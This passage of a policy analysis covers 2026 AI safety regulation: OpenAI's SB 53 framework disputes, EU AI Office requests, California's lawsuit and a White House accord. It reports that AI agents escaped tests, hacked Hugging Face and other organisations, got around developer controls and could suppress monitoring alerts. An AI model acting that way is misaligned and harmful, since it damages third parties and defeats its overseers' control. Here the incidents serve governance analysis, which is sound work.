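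OpenAI's framework includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" among the requirements for a High rating in cybersecurity, and applies them to "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are for a model that works against its operators while the company's own staff are using it, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. High ratings for biology and for AI self-improvement do not carry this requirement.

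SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity but did not appear to have the safeguards that its framework, read literally, required for that rating.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI had already given this interpretation in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a future version.

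The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's table, in the column that describes the risks of a High model. There, OpenAI wrote that a model with long-range autonomy as well as strong hacking skills might get around the company's controls, which would make every other risk harder to manage. The next column, which lists the safeguards, does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI's best argument is that the second column exists to deal with the first. Elsewhere in the framework, the company says it works out how a harm could happen and then chooses safeguards to prevent it. If a model needs autonomy to cause this harm, safeguards against it do little for a model without autonomy. OpenAI also calls the second column's contents "guidelines" in the heading.

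The text still supports The Midas Project's reading better. The safeguards column already has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could have added a second there but did not. A separate table covers long-range autonomy and requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any autonomous model rated High in any category. If OpenAI's reading were right, the line about cybersecurity would add very little to that requirement.

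The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make to argue that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. This claim is therefore something for the company to demonstrate in its safeguards report, where its internal safety group can examine the evidence, and does not appear to be a reason to skip the report.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was written when the framework came out, long before there was a dispute over the line. It interpreted the line as The Midas Project later did, but added "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". That is slightly too strong, given the earlier "probably", but OpenAI's reading was the less natural of the two.

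Even under its own interpretation, OpenAI had to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted it had no robust test for this. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The system card contains evidence on both sides. A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI itself noted "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks. But the model completed none of the multi-stage cyber operations that Irregular, a security company, gave it to plan and carry out.

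OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of any. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading.

OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model only after the fact. By its own account, this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report for internal use would require. So if the duty applied, OpenAI had not met it.

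SB 53 also gave OpenAI a simple way to avoid the problem, because it lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy before it released the model, but a formal change would have invited people to ask whether the old text had required more. Instead, OpenAI kept the text and reinterpreted it, explaining in a note what it said the text had always meant. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

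The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. It has announced no decision since, so companies still do not know whether California accepts a developer's interpretation of its own framework.

In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning the same safeguards. In August, OpenAI introduced monitoring for Astra that reads the model's reasoning and can prompt staff to interrupt a dangerous action, which is much closer to the safeguard it had lacked in February. OpenAI also started rewriting the framework that month, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the rewrite to Astra's hacking ability. The timing suggests that the attack and the new model influenced OpenAI more than the complaint did.

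### Missing risk ratings for Astra

The Midas Project's second complaint, in September 2026, did not depend on an ambiguous phrase. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, the company must place the model in one of three tiers, each with its own safeguards.

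OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and the models' system cards did not mention them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year.

OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most prominent. It treats some related abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself or undermine safeguards, as subjects for research, and OpenAI could argue that this work covers similar ground.

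OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements".

On that account, the Frontier Governance Framework describes what OpenAI already does and adds no new tests. But a promise to give every model a tier for each of four dangers is hard to read as a description of the different system OpenAI already uses. SB 53 also makes the omission of those tiers hard to defend. Either OpenAI assigned them privately, in which case its transparency reports should have summarised the results, or it did not assign them and so failed to follow its framework. It avoids both problems only if the Frontier Governance Framework is not the framework that SB 53 refers to, but Forlini describes it as the document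 the law requires.

This complaint is stronger than the first because an outsider can check it by searching three system cards for the tiers, without having to judge how autonomous a model is.

The possible penalty is small. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. The maximum would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counted separately. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $12 million in about two hours.

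The expense of testing probably doesn't explain the omission, since OpenAI had already tested the models for several of these dangers. Assigning a tier for loss of control may have been awkward after the Hugging Face attack, because a low tier would have been hard to believe and a high one would have brought extra duties and given OpenAI's critics an official document to quote. But the first omission, in June, came before the attack, so OpenAI may simply not have connected its new legal document to how its staff prepared system cards.

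OpenAI does act on this danger without publishing a rating for it. Two weeks after the complaint, it dropped the release of a newer Astra model that fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Nothing public links that decision to the complaint. Holding back a finished model is a much bigger sacrifice than publishing a rating, so OpenAI was apparently willing to make sacrifices for caution but did not publish the rating that outsiders could have used to judge it.

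### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but a lawyer could dispute whether they deceived the company and whether the risk of catastrophe had risen. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, after Hugging Face had reported it.

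On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that no other major AI developer had called for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, when the Hugging Face attack took place. Developers would have to monitor these models for attempts to breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. They would also have to protect their own systems better throughout development.

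The proposal would have covered OpenAI's worst incident, which counts in its favour. But OpenAI had announced monitoring of Astra's training and evaluation two weeks earlier, so compliance would have cost it less than its rivals, giving it a commercial reason to want the requirement applied to them too.

OpenAI may also have expected a stricter law and tried to shape it. The timing fits Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's account of self-regulation, in which companies improve enough to make a campaign for harsher rules less attractive. OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of an incident. For example, it would not clearly cover the agents' takeover of a disused German wiki unless the agents exposed confidential information.

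If OpenAI hoped to limit the changes to that, it failed. In November the Governor of California announced recommendations, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that the state set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development. Under these, the state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model, and limit the use of AI that designs its own successors. Newsom had already signed two laws that set up a system for independent organisations to assess AI and a register of AI auditors.

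These are recommendations, and legislators may weaken them as they weakened SB 53. They would replace the law's central idea, that companies write the standards they have to meet. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws by a conservative think tank, defends that idea as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The two complaints against OpenAI suggest a limit to this argument. Even if a company keeps its rules up to date, the state still has to decide whether the company followed them, and California has not yet done so publicly.

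### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among such state laws on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. New York will require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and will fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, described this as the first such requirement in a state law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

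A company that follows SB 53 already has most of the documents it needs for New York's law, so its compliance in January 2027 will show little about how it responds to a new law. The 72-hour reporting deadline is a bigger change because a company has to decide quickly whether an incident must be reported, but outsiders will see little of those decisions.

The companies may also hope that these laws will not last. CSIS notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In the decision model from the first section, this lowers q, the chance that a rule survives until someone enforces it. A lower q should discourage spending on duties that only one state imposes, such as Illinois's audits, more than spending on a framework that several states and the EU all require.

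### Are the embedded evaluators early compliance?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies, more than a year before Illinois's first audits. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

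If these companies were preparing for Illinois, they were unusually early, since many developers left their Seoul frameworks and European training-data summaries until late. Starting early would make some sense for audits, because a company has to organise its records before an auditor can check them, but it would not explain why both companies acted within about a month of each other.

The summer's incidents are a more likely cause. Both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and both needed to persuade customers and officials that they had regained control. People have less reason to trust a company's own assurances after such an incident, so an outside evaluation becomes more useful. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for stronger safety standards across the industry and asked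 governments to support independent assessments. Investors also have reason to want outside evaluations, which can alert them to a dangerous failure before it leads to a lawsuit.

European law may explain the arrangements better than Illinois's law does. The Code of Practice already required both companies to give independent evaluators access, and the AI Office asked both about outside evaluation that autumn. If that pressure led to the arrangements, the companies were complying late with the European rule rather than preparing early for the Illinois law.

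Emails or contracts showing that talks began before July would weaken the explanation based on the incidents. The evaluators' tasks could also help separate the explanations. An auditor normally checks whether a company kept each of its promises, including those about record-keeping, whereas a company responding to an attack would ask evaluators to concentrate on loss of control and security. An evaluator assigned to audit OpenAI would presumably have to ask about the missing risk tiers.

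Other developers' behavior could also help show whether incidents or audit laws are the main reason companies bring in evaluators. Meta disclosed a similar breakout in the summer, as Constantin reported. If incidents are the main reason, Meta should be under nearly as much pressure to bring in evaluators as Anthropic and OpenAI. If audit laws are the main reason, large developers without a recent incident should start bringing in evaluators as 2028 approaches.

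## What happened when governments began to use their powers, 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which AI companies would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July.

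OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The framework had no penalty, but the Commerce Department had shown that it could quickly hurt a developer under a different law. Losing its two best models for nineteen days would cost a large developer far more than the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. OpenAI may have been willing to cooperate anyway, since in May it had volunteered to give the European Commission access to a new model.

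Little is known about how other companies treated the framework. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

### A pledge to hire auditors

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk of xAI signed a second voluntary agreement at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The controls must monitor what a model can do and whether it follows its developer's intentions, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally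 binding' safety commitments* (Duball). They must also give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems.

The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and promised a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quoted him as saying the companies were "going to be policing each other". Chemical companies had trouble policing each other under Responsible Care.

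Companies also helped to write the pledge. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a first version before the meeting, according to a Semafor report cited in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. Even so, some of the accord's commitments, such as having an external auditor and a board committee, are easier to check than most of the 2023 White House pledges.

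Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies that autumn, but the accord may not be why. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR only 16 days after signing, which is very little time to negotiate such close access, so the talks probably began earlier. If so, the accord described something Anthropic already planned to do. Rugaber and colleagues noted that companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had promised them before.

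An audit also depends on staff willing to talk to the auditor. By 2 October, Duball noted, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, during their reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if that is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor.

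### The AI Office's first requests

The European Commission gained its powers on 2 August and first used them on 24 August, when the AI Office sent AI companies a letter headed "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, reported that there were two sets of questions.

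The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release.

The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had either not published a training-data summary or not answered the Commission's earlier, informal questions about copyright.

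The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but treats the 30 or so letters as a single request about systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions, which may reconcile the two versions.

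Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. Talking to the AI Office during the gap year may therefore have spared some companies the formal demand sent to those that ignored its informal questions on copyright. In the decision model, this difference in treatment adds to R, which is what a company loses by waiting.

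Mätzler describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". The letters are written on the assumption that companies used that time to prepare. A company should already have worked out whether its models count as general-purpose and whether they have systemic risk, written its documentation and appointed a representative. It should also have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to do what its three chapters require. A company that did none of this can write the documents now, but it would struggle to pass off a report written in September as one completed before a release the previous November.

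A company that does not reply to a request may not be fined immediately. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request is punishable on its own. Euractiv describes a slower process, in which the Commission first sends another request and may fine the company if it ignores that one too.

On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's attacks, in which agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Uuk, in November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

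On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, four months after it gained its powers, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine under these rules.

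### Can a fine reach conduct from before August 2026?

Whether the Commission can fine a company for a breach that began before it gained its powers probably depends on whether the breach was still going on when it gained them. Suppose a company released a model in November 2025 without a training-data summary. If it published the summary on 20 July 2026, the breach ended before anyone could punish it. If it published on 10 September, the breach continued for 39 days after the powers began, and the Commission can fine the company for at least those days. The company could still dispute the size of the fine, because the Commission has to weigh how long a breach lasted, and the company could argue that only the 39 days should count, not the full ten months.

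Companies have a good argument against fines for breaches that ended before August. The duties on general-purpose models already applied, but the Act's article on fines for those models did not apply until 2 August 2026. EU law also forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when an offence took place, and EU courts have used that principle in competition cases. The Commission could answer that the duties were already binding and that companies had known the maximum fine since 2024. No court has ruled on the question.

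This matters for the planned investigations, because the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins happened before August. The Commission could avoid much of the problem by investigating what was still wrong after 2 August, such as a weak risk assessment that a company had not corrected. Its November questions about what the companies had changed would help.

An incident from May 2026 may be easier to punish. OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Brussels had admitted OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required. If the duty applied, OpenAI was still in breach after the Commission gained the power to fine it.

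### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still being tested?

OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the Act does not cover the attacks, because they happened during internal tests and the Act exempts research.

The argument for a wide exemption starts with the Act's definitions, as Huxiu sets them out. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, meaning that it makes the model available in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that an unreleased model has no provider, so nobody owes duties for it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product reaches the market.

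The Commission interprets the exemption much more narrowly. It told Soares that companies must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Act partly supports this reading, since the duty to notify the Commission can begin well before release and would make little sense if the Act did not cover models in development. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that companies cannot assume an in-house model is exempt.

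The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as something a developer does on purpose to gather data about how a system performs its intended task. OpenAI's agents did act in the real world when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not intend the attack, so a court might find that this exclusion does not apply.

The companies seem to have the stronger argument on the definitions, but the Commission seems to have the stronger one on the early duties, at least for a model that its developer plans to sell. The hardest case for the Commission would be a model that a company builds only for its own use. The Hugging Face attack is an easier case for the Commission if Sol took part and was already on sale in the EU.

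The Commission may not need to win the whole argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell other models with systemic risk and owe duties for those. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If a company tests all its models in the same environments, an unreleased model's escape is also evidence about how well the company manages the risks of the models it sells.

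Even if the Act applies, some of the Commission's powers do not suit this kind of incident. Withdrawing a model from sale has no effect if nobody could buy it. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut the model down and is using another. Pandit suggested measures that apply to the company's testing, such as restricting a model's access to the internet until the company fixes the problem.

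### California's lawsuit

California moved from investigation to lawsuit in about two months. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The case was brought under two older sets of California laws, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public-nuisance laws cover interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

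The state claims under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about safety. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it admitted to investigators. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because the attack at the centre of the case hit one company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta points to the danger for critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. A court will have to decide whether that danger is enough to support the nuisance claim.

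The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation by both defendants, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates. Those orders could matter more to the company than a penalty at the lower end.

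OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it, which included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

OpenAI is right that other developers had similar incidents, but this does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public. Those incidents could even help the state's case. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and a problem that every lab has identified is easier to foresee.

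Bonta also used OpenAI's own publications against it. The complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. The gap between 27 and 80 incidents suggests that publishing less is not safer, since the state faults OpenAI there for disclosing too little, though other developers may conclude that it is.

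### New powers, security incidents or political attention?

Companies changed their conduct in several ways in the second half of 2026, but the EU's powers, the hacking incidents and the political reaction all came within about ten weeks of each other.

| Change in conduct | Date | Most likely cause | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More companies published EU training-data summaries | July to December | New EU powers | Better searching by researchers |
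| OpenAI paused some work on Astra and monitored the model more closely | August | Astra's hacking ability and the July attack | New EU powers |
| Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems | 18 September | Similar disclosures by rivals | The AI Office's questions about security |
| OpenAI halted the release of a new model | 28 September | The model's safety problems | The White House meeting the next day |
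| Six companies promised to hire outside auditors | 29 September | Political attention | The summer's incidents |
| OpenAI notified 100 outside organisations about its models' activity | By 30 September | The summer's incidents | California's investigation |

The training-data summaries are the best evidence that the EU's powers changed what companies did, because an agent's escape gives a company no reason to describe its training data and the White House accord included no commitment to do so. Three Chinese developers that had not signed the accord also appeared in the count only after August. Many models still lacked summaries in December.

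The evidence that the new powers changed how companies handle safety is much weaker. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack and three days before the Commission could fine anyone. The deadline may have influenced Anthropic, but OpenAI's disclosure gave it an obvious reason to check its own tests. Google's announcement in September followed the same pattern. OpenAI's notices to outside organisations went well beyond Europe's concerns, and some recipients would presumably have discovered the activity themselves.

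Political attention is harder to separate from the incidents, because they caused much of it. Soares reported that in September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss slowing the technology down. By then Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed it. All four had commercial reasons to prefer a slowdown that also applied to their rivals.

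The events of June are more useful here because they came before both the Hugging Face attack and the EU's new powers. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, under a formally voluntary framework. OpenAI and European officials were already worried about models that were good at hacking, so concern about the model itself may have contributed to the decision. But the request came from a government willing to take a developer's best models off the market, and the Commission has not yet shown that it would do the same.
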